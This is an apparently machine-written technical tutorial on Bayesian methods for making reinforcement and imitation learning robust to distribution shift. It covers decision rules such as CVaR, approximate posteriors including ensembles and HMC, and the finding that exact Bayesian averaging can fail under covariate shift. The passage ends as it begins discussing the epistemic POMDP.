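# Bayesian methods for making reinforcement and imitation learning robust to distribution shift

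## Distribution shift and what a posterior can do about it

Reinforcement learning and imitation learning both train a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error against a numerical reward, and imitation learning improves it by copying an expert. Policies trained either way often fail under distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions in training and the conditions in use. For example, a driving policy trained on highways might encounter a roundabout, or a robot trained in simulation might encounter a floor with less grip than the simulated one.

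Bayesian methods assign probabilities to several hypotheses about the world instead of committing to the one that best fits the training data. Designers use those probabilities to choose cautious actions, let a policy adapt during a task, keep training from fitting accidental patterns in the data, or decide when to ask a person for help.

### The basic objects

A delivery van controlled by software crosses a hill road every winter morning. The standard model of this control problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states (where the van is and how fast it is moving), actions (brake, accelerate), transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward for each step. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the expected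 sum of rewards over an episode (here, one trip).

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation. It fits a policy to recorded states and actions, such as those of a human driver, by ordinary supervised learning and needs no reward. With discrete actions, the fit minimises the average of −ln π(a | s) over the recorded pairs, so the penalty is large wherever the policy gives the expert's action a small probability (Santana, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025).

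A context is a feature of a situation that stays fixed for a whole episode, such as a road surface that is either dry or icy from end to end on a given morning. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds context into the MDP by splitting the state into a part that can change during an episode and a context that cannot. The context can affect the transitions, rewards, starting state and observations. It may also be hidden. For example, the software in a van with no ice sensor has to infer the road surface from other observations.

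Bayes' rule turns a prior, the probability distribution over hypotheses before the evidence comes in, into a posterior, the distribution afterwards. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. Suppose that one winter morning in eight is icy on this road, and that frost covers the verge on 90% of icy mornings and 30% of dry ones. If the van's camera detects frost, the products are 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.1125 for ice and 0.875 × 0.3 = 0.2625 for dry, which rescale to posterior probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, the hypotheses are often whole MDPs. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) puts the prior on the transition function T and updates it after an observed history h by P(T | h) ∝ P(h | T) P(T).

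Uncertainty about the road surface is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of data, and one touch of the brakes could remove it. Uncertainty about whether a sheep will step into the road is aleatoric. It comes from chance in the environment and remains however well the software knows the road. Rigter and colleagues use the example of an automated taxi service, which can learn during the day which roads are busy, but whether it meets a red light is still a matter of chance. Exact posteriors over MDPs cannot be computed in practice for most problems with large neural networks, so researchers often use the disagreement among separately trained copies of a model (an ensemble) as a substitute measure of epistemic uncertainty.

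The last tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q, by the sum Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)). Suppose a careful human driver takes the hill fast on one morning in ten. A policy that drives fast on half of all mornings has a KL divergence of 0.51 from the human, and a policy that always drives fast has a divergence of 2.30. If the human never drove fast, both figures would be infinite. A KL penalty in training can therefore keep a new policy close to a reference policy, and it most strongly discourages actions that the reference almost never takes.

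### Four kinds of shift

The mildest shift is a new context from the same source as the training contexts. Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, is a standard test. The agent trains on 200 fixed levels of a game and then plays levels from the full distribution. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) describes a stricter version, in which training and test contexts come from the same distribution but never overlap. Researchers often report the generalisation gap, the training return minus the test return. A random policy also has a gap of about zero, so the gap is hard to interpret without the test return.

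The world does not change in such a test, but the agent has seen too few levels to tell which of the many rules that work equally well on those 200 will also work on the rest. It effectively faces a partially observed problem, called the epistemic POMDP, in which it cannot directly observe which of the environments consistent with the data it is in.

Imitation adds a shift that occurs even when the road, the weather and the van are exactly as they were in training. Demonstrations cover the states that an expert visits. A cloned policy makes a small error, reaches a state the expert rarely or never visited, errs more there, and drifts further. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, treats this as a limitation of all variants of behavioural cloning. Suppose the cloned policy slips with probability 1% at each step of a 100-step trip. It is off course for one step on average if it recovers immediately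 from every slip, but for about 37 if it never recovers.

This is usually called covariate shift, because the mix of states changes while the right response to each state stays the same. A standard remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes its loop: run the learned policy, ask the expert for the correct action in the states the policy reached, add the answers to the training set, and retrain. The loop relies heavily on the expert's time, and an estimate of where the policy is uncertain can save some of it.

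The environment can also change between training and use. Ice alters the dynamics, since the same brake pressure gives a longer stop. Dirt on the camera alters the observations. A new contract with higher fines for late parcels alters the rewards. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort such changes by factoring one step of interaction, with state s, observation o, action a, next state s′ and reward r:

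p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

Shift can come from any of these factors. In order, they are the initial state, the observation mechanism, the implementation of the policy (which would change if a network's outputs were rounded to save computation), the transition dynamics and the reward mechanism. The taxonomy separately classifies shifts by whether they happen between training and use, during ongoing interaction, or both.

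Under this scheme, a clone's drift away from the demonstrated states is not a shift, because none of the five generating mechanisms has changed. That rule is sensible for tracing causes but too narrow for judging remedies, since the drifting clone still acts on inputs that its training data barely covered.

In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has an accurate camera. Then the probability of starting on the left falls to 0.3 and, at the same time, the camera image becomes mirrored. The agent still observes "left" 70% of the time at the start, so Bayesian updating on those first images cannot reveal the change. The agent can detect it only after moving and seeing the image shift in the wrong direction.

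Finally, conditions may lie outside anything sampled in training. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats test contexts within the range of the training contexts as interpolation and those beyond it as extrapolation. A test with several context variables can involve both. A more extreme case is a change in something the designers never varied. Wibowo and colleagues list an experiment by Shakerimov, Alizadeh and Varol (2023), who trained a pendulum controller in simulation with randomised physical parameters and then tried it on a real pendulum with an extra weight that the simulator did not model.

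These kinds of shift overlap. Low friction is a change in dynamics, and it may also fall outside the range of friction sampled in training. For a Bayesian method, the important factor is the prior probability of the true condition. If that probability is zero, the prior is misspecified and no evidence can correct it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and the posterior probability stays zero.

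### Robustness to one shift does not establish robustness to another

Papers often describe a method as robust to distribution shift after testing one or two disturbances. Wibowo and colleagues re-examined published benchmarks to see whether such claims carry over to other disturbances. In the driving simulator CARLA, seven image-based reinforcement learning methods were trained on highways and then tested in new weather and on new road layouts. SVEA's return was about 90 in training and 98 under mild changes of weather and light, but 3.3 on layouts with roundabouts, narrow roads and tunnels. SRM's return was 92 in training, 90 under the mild changes and 13 on the new layouts. The training figures are estimates read off published learning curves, which is accurate enough for falls of this size. Both disturbances belong to the same factor of the taxonomy, the initial state, so a single test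 does not establish robustness even within one factor.

The contrast between factors is just as plain for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, earned 5,751 there without disturbance. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut that to 901 when the experimenters added it to the observations, and to 3,790 when they added it to the actions. (Equal noise levels need not be equally severe disturbances, so this does not rank the two.)

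Wibowo and colleagues also ran gridworld experiments in which agents kept learning after the change. The ranking of the methods depended on what had changed. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines performance and speed of recovery, DQN scored 0.84 and PPO 0.39 after a change in dynamics, while PPO scored 0.73 and DQN 0.53 after a change in the observation mechanism. The smaller differences are unreliable because each condition had five runs and results varied widely between them.

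None of these methods is Bayesian, but Bayesian methods have the same limitation. A posterior over friction can protect against unfamiliar friction, but not against a dirty camera unless the hypotheses include dirty cameras.

### Acting on a posterior

In the earlier example of the frosty hill road, the posterior is 0.7 for dry and 0.3 for icy. Driving fast earns 10 if the road is dry and −4 if it is icy. Driving slowly earns 5 either way. Choosing the van's speed requires a decision rule as well as the posterior, and reasonable rules give different answers.

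The most common rule is to choose the action with the highest mean. Driving fast has a mean of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−4) = 5.8, compared with 5 for driving slowly, so the van drives fast and skids on three such mornings in ten.

The worst-case rule compares −4 with 5 and selects slow. It would select slow even if the probability of ice were one in a million, because it ignores probabilities. This becomes a serious problem in richer models. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) considers the Dirichlet prior, a common choice for unknown transition probabilities. Under this prior, no amount of data rules out any set of transition probabilities, so the worst case over the full posterior is useless as a guide. One alternative is to take the worst case over a finite set of environments chosen to represent the posterior.

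Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the two: the average outcome over the worst fraction α of cases. For a return Z, the definition that Rigter and colleagues use is

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_γ(Z) dγ

where VaR_γ(Z), the value at risk, is the smallest z such that Z ≤ z with probability at least γ. Setting α = 1 gives the mean, and letting α shrink to 0 gives the worst case. Take α = 0.5 for fast driving. The worst half of cases consists of all the icy mornings, with probability 0.3, plus 0.2 worth of dry ones, so the CVaR is (0.3 × (−4) + 0.2 × 10) / 0.5 = 1.6. Slow driving still scores 5 and wins.

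Only part of the dry probability enters that sum. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, state the general point: when a lump of probability sits at the cutoff, CVaR counts only the fraction needed to fill the tail. A popular shortcut averages all outcomes at or below the cutoff, which is correct for continuous distributions. Here the cutoff is 10, so the shortcut would average everything and return 5.8, the plain mean, with all the caution gone. (Besbes and Rieger work with losses and write the level as the share left out, so their CVaR at 0.99 is an average over the worst 1%.)

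CVaR is relevant to distribution shift because it also equals the lowest mean that an adversary could produce by reweighting the outcomes without increasing any probability by more than a factor of 1/α. At α = 0.5, the adversary can at most double a probability, so the probability of ice rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and the mean is 0.6 × (−4) + 0.4 × 10 = 1.6, as before. As Godbout and Durand note in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), the reweighting multiplies probabilities, so it affects only events with nonzero probability. If the posterior gives a flooded road zero probability, lowering α will not change that.

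The data do not determine α either. On this road, fast driving is better than slow driving when α is above 0.84 and worse when α is below it.

Sampling also gives a simple approximation of CVaR. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a method from Chen and Bowling (2012) that draws N environments from the posterior, keeps the k in which the policy does worst, and picks one of those at random. Fast driving is worth 2.86 on average with k = 1 and N = 2, and 1.77 with k = 5 and N = 10. This value approaches 1.6 as N grows with k/N fixed at 1/2.

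Designers must still choose which distribution to take the tail of. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) averages the return within each environment and then takes the tail of those averages. Rigter and colleagues take the tail of the total return, which accounts for chance within each environment as well as differences between environments. Suppose fast driving on a dry road earned 12 or 8 with equal chance instead of a sure 10. The CVaR over environments would stay at 1.6, while the CVaR of the total return would fall to 0.8.

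A cautious rule that takes less computation is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. Fast driving has a standard deviation of about 6.4, so a multiplier of 0.2 lowers its score to about 4.5, below that of slow driving. Slow driving scores higher for any multiplier above roughly 0.125. This rule requires only an estimate of spread, which an ensemble can provide, but it penalises unexpectedly good outcomes as well as bad ones.

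All the rules so far take the uncertainty as given. The van could instead test its brakes at the foot of the hill to learn whether the road is dry or icy, which would lower its reward by 0.5. It would then drive fast if the road is dry and slowly if it is icy, for a mean reward of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 − 0.5 = 8.0. That is higher than the mean for driving either fast or slowly without the test. By the mean, the test would be worth doing even if it lowered the reward by up to 2.7.

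| Rule | Fast | Slow | Brake test, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.8 | 5 | 8.0 |
| Worst case | −4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| CVaR, worst half | 1.6 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Mean − 0.2 standard deviations | 4.5 | 5 | 7.5 |

The worst-case rule is the only one under which the test isn't worth buying. It considers only the scenario where the road is icy, and driving slowly is right there even without the test, so the test would waste money. Strict pessimism can therefore discourage gathering information that would make pessimism unnecessary.

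The rules also differ in the kind of policy the van needs on the road. For a single decision, the mean, the worst case, CVaR and the standard-deviation penalty all produce a fixed instruction that an ordinary policy π(a | s) can carry out, so the Bayesian work is finished before the trip begins. For longer episodes, Rigter and colleagues, as well as Godbout and Durand, point out that the best policy for the CVaR of a total return may depend on the history of the episode, even when the MDP is fully known.

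The brake test is useful only to a policy that can remember the result and use it further up the hill. A policy is Bayes-adaptive if it conditions on the episode's history in this way, so that its behaviour changes with its belief about the environment. Over many steps, such a policy does better even on the plain mean wherever ordinary driving gives clues about the surface.

A policy can ask for help only if someone is available to answer. A dispatcher who knows the state of the road could be as valuable as the brake test, if the dispatcher can be reached in time and is right. DAgger needs its expert for every new batch of states during training. If nobody is available, a policy may still be able to stop. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies imitators that are allowed to abstain when the dynamics change arbitrarily. It derives guarantees from demonstrations in the original environment and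 unlabelled trajectories from the changed one. Abstaining protects only when doing nothing is safe, as it is for a van still parked at the foot of the hill.

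## Approximating the posterior, and how it can mislead under shift

The posterior for the frosty road covered two hypotheses and took only a few lines of arithmetic to compute. When a neural network predicts the stopping distance or chooses the van's speed, the hypotheses are the possible settings of its weights, which are far too numerous to enumerate. Researchers therefore approximate the posterior, and approximations that look equally good on familiar data can behave very differently under shift.

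### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

For weights w and training data D, Bayes' rule gives

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / ∫ p(D | w′) p(w′) dw′

The numerator is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights, but the denominator sums it over all settings. A small network with two hidden layers of 256 units that sorts 28-by-28-pixel images into ten classes has about 269,000 weights. A grid with only ten values per weight would have about 10^269,000 points. The network's output is also a nonlinear function of its weights, so no formula gives the sum directly. *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) names the same two obstacles, dimension and nonlinearity.

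Making a prediction requires another integral of the same size, the Bayesian model average:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y | x, wₛ)

The right-hand side averages the predictions of S networks drawn from the posterior. The methods below all produce such networks, but they differ in how closely the networks' distribution matches the posterior.

Ordinary training avoids both integrals by searching for the single most probable setting of the weights, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) network. If the prior on each weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ², the MAP network minimises

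−ln p(D | w) + Σᵢ wᵢ² / (2σ²)

The second term is the familiar penalty called weight decay. It shrinks every weight that does not help to fit the data.

*Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Vaart, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because its training targets are uncertain, unlike in image classification, where the correct labels come with the data. In Q-learning, a network Q(s, a) predicts the return after each action, and its training target is the latest reward plus the network's own prediction for the next state. A sound posterior therefore has to pass the uncertainty in that prediction back from later states to earlier ones.

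### The common substitutes

An ensemble is the simplest substitute. The designer trains M networks separately from different random seeds, which set the starting weights and data order, and averages their predictions. In the bootstrap version, each member trains on its own resample of the data. The resample is drawn with replacement and contains about 63% of the distinct examples. Van der Vaart notes that without a method like this, members with the same architecture tend to converge on the same predictions. Another method is to add a randomised prior function, which is a fixed, untrained network, to each member's output so that members keep generalising differently where data are missing.

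Disagreement among the members, the stand-in for epistemic uncertainty, is the standard deviation of their mean predictions:

u(x) = √[ (1/M) Σₖ (fₖ(x) − f̄(x))² ]

Here fₖ(x) is the mean prediction of member k and f̄(x) is the average over members. Suppose five members predict the van's stopping distance on a dry road as 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 metres, so their disagreement is 0.6 metres. On a surface missing from the training data, they predict 20, 28, 35, 42 and 50 metres, and the disagreement rises to 10.5 metres. If all five predicted 20 metres on ice, the disagreement would be zero even though every prediction would be wrong.

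Each ensemble member can also predict a spread around its own mean, which represents randomness in the environment. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) separates this randomness from epistemic uncertainty in predicted returns, using the variance across members to measure the epistemic part. The scale of disagreement depends on the task, as *UNIQ* (2026) points out, so a threshold that works for one robot may not work for another without recalibration. Designers use the disagreement as a penalty when a policy learns from a fixed dataset, or as a signal to call an expert.

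Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random subset of the network's connections at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) left it on at prediction time, so repeated passes over the same input give different answers. The spread of these answers is used to estimate posterior uncertainty. This takes little compute, but the family of distributions that dropout can represent is fixed in advance, and van der Vaart notes that nobody knows how such a choice affects accuracy in a deep network.

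The Laplace approximation centers a Gaussian on the MAP weights and sets its width from the curvature of the negative log posterior there. For a single weight with curvature 25, the standard deviation is 1/√25 = 0.2. For the small network above, the curvature matrix would have about 73 billion entries, so practitioners often apply the method only to the last layer and fix all other weights at their MAP values. Even with the full matrix, the approximation describes only one of the posterior's many peaks.

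Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest to the exact posterior. It treats −ln[p(D | w) p(w)] as a landscape and the current weights as a ball on it. In each round, the algorithm gives the ball a random push, follows its path through many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that corrects for the error due to finite step size. In the long run, the resulting positions are draws from the posterior. Every step needs the gradient over the whole training set. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) used about 10,000 steps per draw for most of its fully connected networks. Those networks were small by 2021 standards, yet a chain of 100 draws took 1.5 to 3 hours on eight graphics processors or a comparable machine.

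Some Monte Carlo methods reduce computation by estimating the gradient from small batches, and they add random noise to each update. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, observe that the resulting samples are often too alike. To fix this, they write each weight matrix as a product of several matrices, which makes the sampler explore more widely.

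| Method | Training | Prediction | Weights to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single MAP network | One run | One pass | One set |
| Ensemble of M | M runs | M passes | M sets |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run | Several passes | One set |
| Last-layer Laplace | One run plus the last layer's curvature | One pass plus repeated last-layer sampling | One set and a small matrix |
| HMC with S draws | Thousands of full-data gradients per draw | S passes | S sets |

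Ensembles need more compute than a single network, but *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes them as usually needing less compute to train than Monte Carlo sampling or variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

### The pixel that was always black

Izmailov and colleagues found that robustness to several kinds of covariate shift got worse as one moved down that table towards the exact posterior. They traced much of the failure to inputs that never varied in training.

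Suppose the mount of the van's camera keeps the corners of every training image black, so those pixels are always zero. The weights attached to them then cannot affect any prediction on the training data. Izmailov and colleagues prove that if an input is zero in every training example, and the prior treats its weight as independent of the other weights, then the weight's posterior is identical to its prior. This is because the likelihood does not depend on the weight, so Bayes' rule multiplies its prior by a constant. In MAP training, by contrast, weight decay penalises the weight and the rest of the loss does not depend on it, so the minimum is at zero.

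Suppose low sun now raises 100 corner pixels from 0 to 1. One hidden ReLU unit, which outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise, receives 0.5 from the rest of the image. Each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the value Izmailov and colleagues used for their Gaussian prior on digit images. In the MAP network, the corner weights are zero, so the unit still outputs 0.5. In a network drawn from the posterior, the corners add a random amount with standard deviation √100 × 0.1 = 1. The unit then outputs zero in 31% of draws and far too much in many others.

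Because the random weights have mean zero, averaging over draws would cancel this noise in a linear model, and the average prediction would equal the MAP prediction. But the ReLU unit sets negative totals to zero and keeps positive ones, so its average output rises from 0.5 to 0.70, or to 1.07 with 400 lit pixels. Later layers then receive values that never occurred in training.

The argument extends from black pixels to any linear relation that holds throughout the training data. Suppose the van has two speed sensors, one on the wheels and one using radar, and they agreed on every training trip. Only the sum of their two weights affects the fit, so the difference between the weights has the same distribution in the posterior as in the prior. On ice the wheels can lock while the van keeps sliding at 40 km/h. The readings are then 0 and 40, and a network drawn from the posterior multiplies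 that gap by an arbitrary number. The MAP network splits the weight equally and responds as if both sensors read 20, which is stable but wrong. MAP training therefore works well when the new variation is noise but poorly when it carries information.

Convolutional networks reuse weights across the image, so a black corner alone need not harm them. But they have the same weakness if all the small patches their first layer processes satisfy a common linear relation.

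### How large the failure was

The investigation began with an earlier result by Izmailov, Vikram and others. They used HMC to sample the weights of a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On clean test images, the Bayesian average was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the single MAP network. But on images with the strongest level of pixelation, the Bayesian average scored 44%, while the MAP network scored 69%.

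Izmailov and colleagues then used smaller architectures to compare HMC with a MAP network and an ensemble of ten MAP networks across many corruptions. On handwritten digits (MNIST) with added fog or brightness, the accuracy of a convolutional network sampled by HMC under a heavy-tailed prior fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90%. When the test images were photographs of house numbers, the convolutional HMC networks were nearly 20 points less accurate than either the MAP network or the ensemble.

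Two further experiments support the explanation. The first-layer weights in the posterior draws matched the prior almost exactly along directions in which the training images barely varied, while the MAP weights there were close to zero. Adding noise along the 50 least variable directions degraded the Bayesian average but barely affected the MAP network. With noise along the 50 most variable directions, the two were about equally robust.

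HMC does not fail under every distribution shift. It was competitive on rotated, scaled and shifted digits, where the transformations largely preserve the relations among pixels. It also did better than a single network with spurious cues, when ten pixels revealed the class in training but not at test time. A convolutional network scored 64% with HMC and 49% with MAP training, while an ensemble scored 73%.

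Features are more likely to stay constant by chance in a small training set. With 50 training digits, HMC reached 53% accuracy and MAP training 66%; with 1,000, both reached 90%. A reinforcement learning agent can have the same problem even with millions of frames if they come from only a handful of contexts. If every training road is dry, collecting more frames doesn't help determine the weight on an ice sensor.

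A defender of the exact posterior could reply that its poor guesses reflect real uncertainty, because the data do not determine those weights. Izmailov and colleagues answer that a person can still easily recognise the pixelated images, and that a model with good uncertainty estimates should not become completely unsure after a mild disturbance. Their measurements partly support the defender. HMC's probabilities were better than the MAP network's on average, though much worse than the ensemble's under heavy corruption. Under the highest level of pixelation and impulse noise, they were worse than the MAP network's too.

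### Repairing the prior, and why ensembles escape

The posterior matches the prior wherever the data don't constrain the weights, so the proposed fix is to change the prior. Izmailov and colleagues' EmpCov prior gives the first-layer weights a Gaussian distribution with covariance aΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, a sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. A direction in which the inputs never vary then has a prior variance of only ε. If the corresponding standard deviation is 0.001, the 100 lit corner pixels add noise of 0.01 instead of 1.

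With this prior, HMC became competitive with ensembles for fully connected networks on digits and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. HMC still did worse than MAP training on photographs with altered contrast. For convolutional networks on digits, the prior helped little until the researchers added another one designed for that case. The first prior did not help with the spurious cues either, because those pixels varied strongly in training and the prior therefore allowed large weights on them.

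Other priors have different aims. *Feature Preserving Shrinkage on Bayesian Neural Networks via the R2D2 Prior* (2025) reports that Gaussian priors inflate the variance of predictions, and instead uses a prior that pulls irrelevant weights towards zero. Shrinkage alone may not be enough, since Izmailov and colleagues had tried several heavy-tailed priors and none fixed the failure under noise, fog and brightness. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) let the prior depend on the new inputs as well as the training inputs, so that uncertainty rises far from the training data. If a van can stop when uncertainty is high, this adaptive prior is more useful than EmpCov, which suppresses the response to unfamiliar variation. EmpCov suits a van that has to drive through glare.

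Ensembles avoid the black-pixel failure because each member is a MAP network whose useless weights are already near zero, so their average is protected too. Monte Carlo dropout is similarly protected, since dropping a zero weight changes nothing. The protection comes from weight decay, not from having several members. Izmailov and colleagues found that without explicit regularisation, the useless weights stay at their random starting values.

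This also limits what disagreement can detect. If all members have zero weight on the ice sensor, they will agree perfectly when the sensor first activates. A randomised prior function would restore some disagreement because its fixed random weights never shrink, but it would also restore some of the noise.

Whether better inference improves robustness therefore depends on the prior. It can do so if the prior is sensible in the directions the data leave open, which matter most under shift. The default Gaussian prior was an arbitrary assumption, and more exact inference reproduced it more exactly. Ensembles did better in these tests partly because they did not approximate the posterior well, so their success is not evidence of accurate inference.

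### Later tests of the finding

Later theoretical work supports this mechanism. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) uses a Laplace argument to show that the posterior covariance equals the prior covariance in every weight-space direction where the likelihood is flat, and checks this on posterior samples. A full Laplace approximation would therefore also have the black-pixel problem. The last-layer version avoids it in the first layer by keeping those weights fixed, but it may then add very little.

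In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) ran a broad test on natural shifts. They trained networks to recognise sleep stages in brain and muscle recordings of ordinary mice, then tested them on five groups that differed in genotype, laboratory or species. The table gives results for U-Sleep, one of their two architectures. Macro F1 is an accuracy score that weights the sleep stages equally. The last column is the probability that a shifted recording gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights an optimiser passes through late in training, and MultiSWAG combines ten such fits.

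| Method | Macro F1, familiar | Macro F1, shifted | Detecting shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single MAP network | 89.7 | 76.0 | 0.72 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 89.7 | 76.0 | 0.72 |
| Noisy-gradient Monte Carlo | 91.7 | 80.6 | 0.78 |
| SWAG | 91.7 | 79.2 | 0.82 |
| Ensemble of ten | 91.7 | 82.1 | 0.81 |
| MultiSWAG | 91.9 | 82.5 | 0.83 |

Averaging networks from separate training runs helped most, and its benefit was much larger under shift than on familiar data. The gain was smaller with the second architecture, where accuracy rose from 77.1 for the single network to 79.7 for the ensemble. An older sleep-scoring program with no Bayesian averaging matched the ensemble's accuracy and detected shifted recordings better than any method in the table, with a score of 0.88. The study did not include HMC, and most of its samplers started from the MAP network, so it does not overturn the 2021 result.

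Uncertainty scores that detected shift well did not work as well for every other purpose. When Sørensen and colleagues used the same scores to find moments where two human experts disagreed, Bayesian averaging did not systematically improve the results. It helped more when the U-Sleep network could withhold its least certain answers. There, MultiSWAG roughly halved the average error over all levels of withholding, from 0.054 to 0.026. A designer who wants a policy to ask for help needs to test the uncertainty score on that decision.

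It is less clear whether approximating the posterior around each ensemble member is worth the extra work. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) finds that large plain ensembles match or beat the more elaborate ones on familiar data, and that the elaborate ones trade performance on familiar data for better performance under shift. MultiSWAG did not show this trade-off in the sleep study, but it also did not consistently beat the plain ensemble.

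Whether Laplace variants outperform a single network on corrupted digits depends on the corruption. In *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025), the single network had an average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of 0.291 under fog, while the Laplace variants ranged from 0.293 to 0.350. On images reduced to their edges, the single network scored 2.78 and the best variant scored 1.33.

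### Uncertainty estimates in reinforcement learning

Van der Vaart's thesis tests whether the usual assumptions behind Bayesian Q-learning fit the data that agents actually produce. The tests use a temperature T, which raises the posterior to the power 1/T. At T = 1 the agent samples from the posterior itself, and as T approaches 0 the samples collapse onto MAP networks. If the prior and likelihood were right, theory would favour T = 1. On four simplified Atari games, lower temperatures earned higher returns, even though van der Vaart had tuned the settings for T = 1 on one of them. (In the image tests of Izmailov and colleagues, lowering the temperature to 0.01 helped against some kinds of noise but brought no significant improvement on average.)

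The prior was part of the cause. The weights of trained agents had heavier tails than a Gaussian. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, raised returns at T = 1. A prior fitted to the weights of agents trained on unrelated tasks raised returns further and nearly closed the gap in three of the four games.

The likelihood was also wrong. Bayesian Q-learning usually assumes that the gap between a prediction and its target is Gaussian, but statistical tests rejected this on every benchmark in the thesis. With a likelihood fitted to the observed gaps, agents sampling at T = 1 beat the MAP agents in three games, but all of them did far worse than agents with the Gaussian likelihood, and on the fourth game they learned nothing. The fitted likelihood has a sharp peak, which probably makes it difficult to optimise.

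Van der Vaart also trained an ensemble by sequential Monte Carlo, which reweights the members and moves them with Monte Carlo steps as data arrive. The members continued to disagree strongly in states the agent had not visited, as they should. The ensemble explored better than a plain bootstrapped ensemble on all four test tasks, but only about as well as one with randomised prior functions on the Deep Sea tasks, where a single long sequence of correct moves leads to the reward. Van der Vaart concludes that Bayesian agents of this kind rarely beat their non-Bayesian counterparts. These experiments cast doubt on the posterior's assumptions, but they measured learning within an environment, not robustness to a change in it.

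The thesis suggests that Bayesian methods may work better in agents that learn a model of the environment, because an MDP's transition probabilities provide a natural likelihood. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) examined ensemble disagreement under shift in the world model of one such agent, Dreamer. Dreamer compresses camera images into an internal state, predicts how that state will evolve, and trains its policy on the predicted trajectories. On four simulated control tasks, they started 50-step trajectories from familiar and unfamiliar states and compared the predicted body positions with those from the simulator.

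Disagreement among five predictors was high at the unfamiliar starts but quickly fell to the level seen at familiar starts, even as the error in the predicted positions kept growing. The imagined trajectories appeared to drift towards regions well covered by the training data, where the predictors agree, regardless of what the real body would have done. In the van's case, the model would start from a skid but soon predict an ordinary drive on a dry road, with low uncertainty. The imagined rewards were also systematically too high.

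In a comparison on a simulated running robot, a model that predicted physical quantities such as joint angles behaved differently. From unfamiliar starting states, its predictions became unstable and the ensemble's disagreement stayed high, so the error was at least visible. The comparison is qualitative, and Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starting states because the ensemble disagreed strongly about them, so the experiment could not reveal shifts that the ensemble missed from the first step.

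They suspect that the structure of the compressed model causes the problem and that better uncertainty estimates alone would not solve it. When the model received a new camera image at every step, the images corrected its internal state and an initially large error shrank. A policy learning from imagined trajectories does not get this correction, unlike an agent acting in the world.

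## Generalising from limited training situations: the epistemic POMDP

An exact posterior would not by itself make a policy generalise. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that earns the most reward in its training environments, and that policy can perform poorly in new environments, even ones drawn from the same distribution. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) attributes this failure to the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. Ordinary training gives the agent no reason to take that uncertainty into account.

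### A visible task with a hidden part

Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in zoos it has never visited. It can follow a hand-drawn map, which always marks the otter enclosure, or it can peek through the windows, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo. The map is better in the training zoos because the robot can learn to read every training map perfectly, so reinforcement learning produces a robot that follows maps. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better in new zoos by peeking. More practice in the same zoos cannot teach it to peek, because peeking is the worse strategy in all of them.

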